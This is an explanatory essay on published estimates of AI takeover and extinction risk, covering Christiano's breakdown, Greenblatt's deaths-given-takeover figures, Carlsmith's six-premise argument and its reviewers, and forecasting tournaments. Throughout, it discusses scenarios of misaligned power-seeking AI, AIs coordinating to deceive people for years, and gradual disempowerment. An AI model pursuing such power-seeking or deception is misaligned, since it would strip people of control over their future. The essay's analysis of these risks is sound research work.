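# Probability estimates for AI takeover and how their definitions shape them

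## What a probability of AI takeover has to specify

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values hold decisive power over the world, whether or not people die. Estimates of the probability that AI will cause a takeover, or a related disaster such as human extinction, range from a fraction of one percent to near certainty. People in the field often call such an estimate a "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. The estimates come from philosophers' step-by-step arguments, forecasting tournaments, surveys, and company executives answering questions on stage. The philosopher Toby Ord gave one in ten for an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, while the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

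"Doom" has no agreed meaning. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Someone who hears 10% from one speaker and 25% from another therefore cannot tell which is more worried. People also repeat numbers more readily than definitions, and two widely quoted figures changed meaning as they were repeated.

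### Two figures and their misquotation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* both reproduce the post. The event in Hubinger's estimate is the death of all humans, and the period runs to September 2036.

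A week later, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted that sentence correctly but restated it a few lines later as a chance of more than 10% that AI "will destroy us by 2030". The date probably comes from Coxon, who gave no probability. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) attributes it to him, not to Hubinger. The error more than halves the period the estimate covers. If the danger were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10% chance by September 2036 would imply only about 4% by the end of 2030, while 10% by the end of 2030 would imply roughly 22% by September 2036. The danger is surely not spread evenly, but the calculation gives an idea of how much changing the deadline can change an estimate.

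Another retelling, Maxwell's (2026) *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported the figure as the risk "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post has no such condition. Adding it turns a forecast that allows for safeguards working into one that assumes they fail.

The estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has drifted further from its original meaning. In 2023 he gave a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023). That same year The Blaze, citing a Daily Mail story, reported those as his odds of AI "destroying humanity". When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) two years later, Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that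 they go "really, really well". He named no event and no date. The reporters of Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) interpreted "badly" as the destruction of humanity.

A later post treated the gloss as Amodei's own estimate. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, launched a dashboard of risk forecasts made by AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the post announcing the dashboard, attributes to Amodei a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades and links to the Axios report, which gives no such deadline. It then contrasts his 25% with an expert panel's 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Some of that gap may well be real disagreement, but the two numbers don't show how much, because the panel's question counted deaths and a future can go really badly without anyone dying.

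### Four events

Takeover concerns who holds power. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, describes it as a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping, because people failed to build them to do so. He adds that people need not die and that the future may not even be objectively terrible. Ryan Greenblatt uses a stricter definition in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, in which AIs that act egregiously against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. His definition excludes cases where the AIs buy that power from humans in deals they largely honour.

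An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction and a dictatorship that never ends are both examples. Because the loss must be permanent, a tyranny that AI kept in power for a thousand years would be horrific but not an existential catastrophe if people later recovered and flourished.

Extinction means the death of all humans, although some forecasting questions also count a fall in population below a small threshold. In its questions, the Forecasting Research Institute defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This definition covers only deaths, not who governs afterwards or whether civilisation recovers.

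It is tempting to arrange these as steps on one ladder, from bad to worst. Five cases show why that fails.

| Case | AI takeover | Existential catastrophe | Extinction | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs rule, but humans live comfortably | Yes | Depends on how much of its future humanity has lost | No | No |
| A human group seizes power using AI | No | Only if its rule permanently wastes most of humanity's potential | No | Only if the seizure kills more than 10% |
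| Humans lose influence gradually, with no revolt | Yes if AIs with other values end up in charge; no if the definition requires a seizure | Likely, if the loss is permanent | No | No |
| Terrorists use AI to make a pandemic that kills 15% | No | No, if civilisation recovers | No | Yes |
| Humans knowingly hand over to AI successors | No, if the successors share human values | Disputed | Yes if humans die out, unless the definition exempts informed choice | No, if it happens slowly |

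The pandemic would be the worst disaster in recorded history, but it contributes nothing to a takeover estimate. Comfortable life under AI rule does count as a takeover, though a forecaster who counts deaths would score it as zero because it has no casualties. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on a value judgment about how much humanity loses when it lives well but no longer decides anything. Someone who thinks the loss is small could consistently assign a high probability to takeover and a low one to existential catastrophe.

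People disagree about the knowing handover for a similar reason. If the successors carry on what humans cared about, some would call it the fulfilment of human potential and others the end of it. Greenblatt's definition of extinction excludes cases where humans make an informed decision to cease existing or to change themselves into very inhuman beings.

Disempowerment is humanity's loss of control over its own future. It can happen suddenly, as in a coup, or through ordinary decisions without any revolt, which is called gradual disempowerment. A company replaces staff with AI systems because they are cheaper. A ministry lets an AI draft its policies, then finds that its officials can no longer judge the drafts. An army automates because its rival has. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, but states and companies look after people partly because they need their labour, taxes and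 consent, and each step reduces that need. Eventually, people may still vote and hold office while AI systems make all the decisions that matter. This outcome is hard to forecast because nobody could say exactly when it happened. The institute's dashboard has a separate question on AI-enabled disempowerment because a question about deaths would not cover it.

### What a usable figure states

Anyone who offers a probability of this kind has to state four things before another person can compare it with their own:

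1. The event, with a threshold where there is one. "Most humans die" and "all humans die" can differ by four billion survivors.
2. AI's causal role. In the pandemic case terrorists make the decision and AI supplies the skill. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its AI models about catastrophes in which AI was "the proximate cause", a phrase that still leaves room for argument about the terrorists.
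3. The deadline, which can be a calendar date or a number of years after some milestone.
4. Any condition that the forecaster assumes, such as that nobody slows AI development down, or that companies build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at all.

The conditions attached to an estimate can matter as much as anything else on the list. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15%, allowing for the efforts people will make to prevent it. He said his figure would be more like 50% if people made no effort to avoid takeover, and perhaps 80% to 90% if they continued to make none indefinitely. He also warned that "no effort" is hard to define, because a company that fixes a dangerous product for commercial reasons is already making some effort.

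Hubinger's post meets this standard fairly well. It specifies an event, a cause and a deadline, and it states no condition, which suggests an all-things-considered judgement. Amodei's remark specifies little beyond the involvement of AI.

### Christiano's breakdown

In 2023 Christiano published estimates for several versions of the question, after seeing people misread a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast. Three of the estimates get most of the attention: a 22% chance of AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. By "powerful" he meant AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

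The three overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake. The 22% consists of the 15% for systems that humans build and another 7% for cases where those systems stay in check but build smarter successors that later take over. The 20% consists of 11% for deaths because of a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, whether AI brings them about directly or they come in the upheaval that follows. To reach 46%, Christiano took the whole 22% for takeover, added the 9% for mass death without takeover, and added 15% for other ways of ruining the future, among them a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments and people "driving ourselves crazy". Separating the pieces so that none overlap gives this:

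| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die within ten years | 11% |
| Takeover, and most humans survive the ten years | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die | 9% |
| Neither, but the future is irreversibly damaged | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The split of the takeover cases is approximate because Christiano set no explicit time limit on takeover itself. He later said that almost all of the takeover probability falls within the ten years.

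Of the 46 percentage points in Christiano's estimate of existential risk, 26 belong to futures in which most people are still alive a decade later, and 24 of the 46 involve no takeover. His existential figure is more than twice his takeover figure because he counts so many ways for people to ruin the future while still in charge. Freitas Groff (2023), who estimated AI risk from classes of comparable past events, instead expected existential risk to fall between the odds of extinction and the much larger expected degree of AI control over the world.

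None of his headline numbers is a probability of extinction, although people have quoted them that way. He explained to readers that "most humans" meant more than half, and conceded that it was imprecise to call the 9% an "additional extinction probability". His time limit starts when powerful AI arrives, whereas Hubinger's is ten calendar years, so comparing their figures also requires a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

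Christiano called his numbers best guesses with "0.5 significant figures" and said that on different days he might answer 50%, 66% or 33% to the same question. The difference between his 20% and his 22% is therefore meaningless. Only the 15% had much to do with his day job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that. He also thinks that takeover and mass death are distinct dangers, each quite possible without the other, and that distinction would hold even if the percentages changed considerably.

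His view has also moved since. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). His statement in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) is conditional and, like the September one, contains no percentage. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and says that if that happens "most people could die".

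### From takeover to extinction

Converting a takeover figure into an extinction figure takes one more number, the probability of extinction given takeover:

P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover)

Greenblatt has estimated that last term. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of people then alive would die in expectation, and that literal extinction is about 25% likely. The 50% is an average over scenarios, so it could mean that half of humanity dies in every scenario, or that there are equal chances of everyone dying and no one dying. These imply very different chances of extinction. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin leans towards the second pattern. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because he thinks humans would fight back.

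Greenblatt builds his 25% from three ways in which a takeover could kill people. The largest is industrial expansion. AIs that cared nothing for humans would eventually boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials, and everyone would die as a by-product. But keeping people alive would delay the AIs by perhaps a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could ultimately reach, so a very slight preference for human survival might be enough. He thinks such a preference is about 85% likely, either because the AIs care a little themselves or because someone else with power trades with them for it. After allowing for ways in which a slight preference could fail, he puts extinction through industrial expansion at 15%. AIs that actively want to kill people add about 4%. The violence of the takeover itself adds roughly another 5%, since killing large numbers of people may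 make it easier to win or keep power.

Combining Christiano's 22% chance of takeover with Greenblatt's estimates gives about a 5.5% chance of extinction through takeover and an expected death toll from takeover of about 11% of humanity. These figures are rough because Christiano and Greenblatt define takeover differently. Greenblatt also allows 300 years for extinction to follow takeover. He has said he imagines most of the deaths happening within a few years, but that the last survivors might die much later.

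The weak point is the estimated chance that AIs would care even slightly about humans. One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of the argument but put this chance at no more than 10% to 15%. On Greenblatt's premise that indifferent AIs with full power would kill everyone, that raises the probability of extinction given takeover to at least 85%. The same 22% probability of takeover then implies about a 19% probability of extinction instead of 5.5%. Two people can therefore agree on the probability of takeover and still differ more than threefold on the probability of extinction.

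The conversion can also be run backwards, from Hubinger's 10% for extinction to a probability of takeover. If all of that 10% came through takeover, and takeover were as survivable as Greenblatt thinks, Hubinger would have to put takeover within the decade above 40%, and higher still because Greenblatt's extinctions may take centuries. So Hubinger either thinks takeover is much more likely than Christiano did in 2023, thinks it is much deadlier than Greenblatt does, or has other routes to extinction in mind. His one sentence on X is compatible with all three.

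## Estimates built from arguments: Ord, Carlsmith and their reviewers

Hubinger's post gave a figure without the reasoning behind it. Toby Ord published some of the reasoning behind his estimate, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out his in enough detail for a dozen reviewers to disagree with him step by step.

### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten. He put the total risk from all causes at one in six, so AI accounts for roughly ten of the seventeen percentage points, as *Critical Review of The Precipice* points out. He counts as "humanity" any new moral agents people create, and he deliberately left open how to measure the potential that an existential catastrophe destroys.

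Ord's estimate is a judgement that starts from expert opinion. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an extract from his book in Nautilus, begins with a 2016 survey in which leading AI researchers gave, on average, an even chance that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2061. Ord summed up the experts' view as about a one in two chance that this century will bring AI agents better than people at almost everything. If all the danger comes from such agents, his overall risk of one in ten implies a one in five chance of catastrophe once they exist.

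Ord asked readers to trust only the order of magnitude of his estimates, and said each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%. He also thought that a sceptic who put the risk at one in a hundred was not very far from his own view, since it takes little evidence to move someone between the two figures and either would make AI a global priority.

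Ord never says exactly what his 10% estimate for "unaligned AI" includes, according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. For instance, it is hard to tell whether he counts a permanent dictatorship that relies on obedient AI in this estimate or elsewhere in his total.

Ord's view of the inputs has changed since 2020, and *The Precipice Revisited* gives reasons to move the risk both up and down. Language models are not inherently agents, so the scenario he had concentrated on does not directly apply to them. They are also trained on so much human writing that the difficulty is no longer teaching them what human values are but getting them to care about those values. However, the largest companies in the world have joined the race to build advanced AI, which raises the risk because racing tempts developers to cut corners on safety.

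In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. By this he means systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the pace of science. This is a much shorter timeline than an even chance within a century. If he still put the chance of catastrophe at one in five once such systems exist, and were nearly certain they would arrive by 2120, his total estimate would approach 20%. He may have revised the one in five too.

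### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research. He asked a narrower question than Ord did, about the likelihood of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power because their objectives are flawed. He left out people misusing AI and AI failures that don't involve seeking power.

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems. They have *advanced* capability, which means they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out *plans* using models of the world. They are also *strategically aware*, which means those models capture what gaining power over humans would achieve. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

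| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: by 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, yet still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
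| High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith considers permanent disempowerment by AI and existential catastrophe nearly the same event, so the catastrophe premise hardly changes the result, and his 5% can also serve as an estimate of permanent takeover. It is not an estimate of extinction, because none of the premises requires anyone to die. He thinks misaligned systems could gain much of their power peacefully, by selling things people want.

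The intermediate products are easy to misuse. In a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar lists the 13.5%, rounded to 14%, beside forecasts that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity. A footnote explains where the number comes from, but it is the probability of a very different event, in which AI causes more than a trillion dollars of damage, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

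Carlsmith considered all these numbers rough. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for cases the premises don't cover, such as someone building APS systems out of scientific curiosity.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave no reasons in the note and no new probabilities for the premises. One possible reason appears in his replies to a reviewer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith wrote that he was thinking of revising the disempowerment premise, because an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage may well be able to do everything else. Doubling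 that premise's probability to 80% would alone raise the overall estimate to 10.3%.

### What the reviewers disagree about

Open Philanthropy collected twelve reviews of the report, and the reviewers' overall estimates run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median a little under 3%. In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked its superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions, about the report's premises. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table compares the superforecasters' aggregate answers with his and those of eight reviewers.

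| Forecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
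| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both estimate a 2% chance of disempowerment, but for different reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will build APS systems by 2070. If someone did, his other answers would imply about a 17% chance of disempowerment, roughly ten times his overall estimate and well above the 8% that Carlsmith's imply. The engineer is nearly sure that such systems will be feasible but expects people to catch the failures early, so learning that the systems had been built would barely change the engineer's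 estimate.

Garfinkel's and Lifland's estimates differ by a factor of about 75, and the largest contribution is a fivefold gap on alignment difficulty. Garfinkel thought it could well be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. He was also sceptical of "instrumental convergence", the claim that agents with very different goals will all want power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for the same claim, and his 0.1% for alignment difficulty is the main reason his total is so low.

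Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, disputed the later steps. He argued that human society already contains powerful agents with bad or indifferent aims, and that they keep one another in check. A misaligned AI would face rival AIs, cyber defences, opposing militaries and governments able to bomb its data centres. He thought it could win only if there were a sudden leap in capability or if many systems coordinated to deceive people for years.

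Carlsmith answered by comparing people to chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to them even though no single human rules the world and humans constantly compete with each other. Competing AIs could check one another and still leave people just as powerless. Their failures wouldn't have to be coordinated either, since if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. This seems a good answer to the claim that competition is enough to protect people, though it doesn't show that people would lose the competition.

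Aschenbrenner named correction and catastrophe as his main disagreements with Carlsmith, but his timelines estimate lowers his total more than either. He gives 25% where Carlsmith gives 65%, which divides the product by 2.6, while his lower figures for disempowerment and catastrophe each roughly halve it.

Soares disagreed in the other direction. He thinks few AIs would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so the world may get no useful warning. He expects governments to waste any warning that does come, as he thinks they wasted the lesson of Covid-19 about pandemics. Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents. He wrote that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that kept building AI. Soares conceded that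 this might change minds, but he doesn't expect an accident of just that size.

The superforecasters' answers were close to Soares's on the early premises, but on the disempowerment premise they gave 5% and he gave 95%. Their answers on timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but they expected people to cope with the problems that followed. Multiplying their medians gives about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, 0.5% for disempowerment and 0.2% for existential catastrophe.

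Their estimate differs from Carlsmith's partly because of definitions. They gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise their product from 0.2% to 0.5%, still about a tenth of his 5.1%. The remaining difference is about what AI systems will do and how well people will respond.

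He changed his view only somewhat. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, their record is less proven on such long-range questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower. But he accepted that he had to lower his estimate a little, since he would have raised it if theirs had been higher.

### The dispute over multiplying

When asked directly about the whole argument, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate questions. This proves little by itself, because medians of separate questions need not multiply to the median of the whole. But individual reviewers' estimates show the same pattern. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%. Soares's six off-the-cuff answers multiply to 69%, and the 77% in the table comes from a shorter version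 of the argument.

Soares thinks that multiplying the probabilities of several premises pushes people towards low answers. The multiplication is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier premises came true, but people find it hard to imagine that they did, and they hesitate to write 95% for anything. Someone who gives each premise 50% gets 12.5% with three premises and 1.6% with six, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those two results, and Soares suspects that the format produced it.

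Carlsmith had partly anticipated this by trying a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gave 4.6%. As he admits, this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

Soares also objects to treating catastrophe as the outcome that needs several things to happen, because survival needs several too. Suppose humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival only 22.5% likely. Lifland, a forecaster, made a related point by comparing the problem to board games, in which good players think about how to reach a winning position. For AI, such a position would be a world in which none of the many companies and states will deploy a system that takes over. Asking whether a particular system will take over makes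 it easy to forget how many people have to refrain from deploying one.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments really are conjunctive. For example, splitting the event into parts is the right way to see how unlikely you are to win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought almost any story of AI takeover includes APS systems, enormous damage and disempowerment, so those premises belong in the argument. He doubted that cases outside his premises make up even half of the risk, so by his estimate including them would at most double his total.

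He also noticed a weak point in the survival argument: humanity might survive even if one or more of the three conditions failed. If it had an even chance in those cases, the overall probability of survival would be 61%, not 22.5%. Soares's example shows how much the framing matters, but its conditions need the same care that he asks of Carlsmith.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities matter at least as much. With the catastrophe premise held at 95%, adding ten percentage points to each of the other five raises the estimate from 5.1% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Nobody can tell a 40% chance of alignment difficulty from a 50% one with any confidence, so multiplying the premises can't settle a dispute between 2% and 12%. The separate premises do help people see where they disagree, and the reviews are most useful for that.

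A 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the same method from the hopeful side. The reviewer names five things that could prevent disaster, each with a probability that assumes the others have failed:

- a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents
- a 70% chance that current training methods produce no catastrophic misalignment
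- a 70% chance that better methods solve alignment if current ones don't
- a 60% chance that people shut the AI down after a near miss
- a 20% chance that it could not kill or disempower everyone anyway

For disaster all five must fail, so the calculation is 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%, or 2.6%.

The conditions matter a lot here. If current training has failed to align superintelligence, alignment is probably a hard problem, so it is odd to give the next attempt the same 70%. Lowering both that figure and the chance of a shutdown to 40% triples the result to 7.8%. The 2.6% also covers only misaligned AI. The reviewer puts the chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%, so on this view the 2.6% leaves out most of the danger.

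### Asking about takeover directly

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, estimated the probability of takeover directly instead of multiplying probabilities. In 2022 Lifland, one of its founders, asked members for their probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". Eleven answered. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, which gave an aggregate of 25%.

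The condition excludes futures in which another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, comes before APS systems, but it does not require that anyone build them. Its effect is probably small. If the chance of an earlier catastrophe were 5%, and takeover could not follow one, the unconditional figure would be about 24%.

Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Most members had read or skimmed Carlsmith's report, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings, so unfamiliarity with the argument can't explain much of that range. Selection may explain some of the high average, since many members came from effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. The five who had not been highly engaged in it before joining gave 14%.

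The group also gave a much higher probability than the superforecasters on a similar question. Both estimates were conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can replace human labour across the board) arriving by 2070. Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, while Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Samotsvety's question was broader because it counted every kind of existential catastrophe caused by AI, but Lifland, a member of the group, attributed most of the risk in his own estimate to misaligned takeover.

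## Estimates from tournaments, expert panels and AI forecasters

Samotsvety's forecast came from eleven people, many of them already worried about AI. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which it paid people with opposing views to argue with one another. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI or other threats to humanity.

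### How the tournament worked

Participants first forecast alone. In the second stage they worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, which the organisers combined into mixed teams in the third stage. In the fourth stage each mixed team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts again. The organisers offered each person between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on effort and accuracy, and gave prizes for good explanations.

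Accuracy is easy to reward when a question resolves within two years, but the organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two teams and paying each person more the closer their forecast was to the other team's median, measured by squared distance. If forecasters expect the other team to research a question properly, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

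The tournament used a variant in which participants gave their own forecast and, separately, predicted the answers of the superforecasters and the experts. Suppose the question is extinction from AI by 2100, and the medians turn out to be 0.4% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. Asha, who believes the risk is 20%, predicts medians of 1% and 4%. Ben, who believes it is 0.1%, predicts 0.5% and 1%. Using squared distances in percentage points, they score:

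- Asha: (1 − 0.4)² + (4 − 3)² = 0.36 + 1 = 1.36
- Ben: (0.5 − 0.4)² + (1 − 3)² = 0.01 + 4 = 4.01

The lower score is better, so Asha wins, and her own 20% doesn't affect the result. Mistakes about small probabilities also barely raise the score under this rule. If Ben had predicted that superforecasters would say 0.0004%, a thousand times too low, the mistake would have added only 0.16 points to his score.

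There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works. In an experiment on questions with checkable answers, forecasters using it were as accurate as forecasters rewarded based on the real outcomes, and both did better than a control group with no reward for accuracy. But a group can also agree on an answer without doing any research. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. If they know that one of them always does the research, the other two have to do it as well.

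Private information is harder to deal with because a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't has a reason to ignore it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. That may work for an obscure article in a foreign language, but it works less well for unpublished results inside an AI company, which 50 outsiders would probably all miss.

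### What the two groups predicted

The tournament defined a catastrophe by the Forecasting Research Institute's usual threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its extinction question also counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. The superforecasters' medians were about 2% and 0.38%. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century.

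Neither question was about takeover, and some of the arguments for low extinction figures don't apply to it. Several teams pointed out that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult, and that an AI would have little reason to search every small island and jungle village. That seems right, but an AI could control the world even if people survived in those places.

Months of debate barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs because they would not face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were. Some participants instead blamed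 the format. They had dozens of questions to discuss in comment threads, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts in the top fifth on this measure, the median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3% instead of 12%. This would support the low estimates if people who are better at predicting forecasters were also better at predicting the future. However, superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whose opinions many of them may already have known. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well.

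### Who volunteered and who dropped out

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out much more often, at 51% compared with 19% of superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement argued that experts who spend months discussing the end of the world with strangers are probably unusually open to strange ideas, and so more ready to believe in extinction from AI. Joining was a more ordinary decision for superforecasters, who already had forecasting as a hobby.

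The commenter suggested personality tests and a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields. Without such evidence, the explanation is only a plausible guess. The organisers warned that their experts did not represent their fields, so the 12% does not show what AI experts in general believe. It could still be the better estimate, since some people join effective altruism because they have studied the arguments about AI and found them convincing.

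The answers were not independent of earlier estimates either. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven previous figures, including four of 5% and Ord's one in ten. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, thought many others had treated figures like Ord's as the most alarming opinion a sensible person could hold.

Question wording also affects estimates when probabilities are this small. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version and 1 in 15 million in another. The versions differed in the examples they gave and in whether people answered in percentages or odds. Tournament participants, especially the superforecasters, were probably less susceptible, but even a much smaller effect could substantially change a figure like 0.38%.

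### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

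Even so, the groups were almost equally accurate overall. One reason may be that experts expected faster technological change, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. They predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change.

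The superforecasters underestimated AI, and a survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much correcting for this would change their risk estimates. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters who responded raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts who responded raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So even superforecasters who became certain that AGI was coming would still give estimates well below the experts'.

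The medians on the same assumption were 3% and 7% when the deadline was moved to 2200, which suggests that superforecasters partly expected the danger to come later. Fewer than 25 AI experts answered these questions, so their figures could easily have been different.

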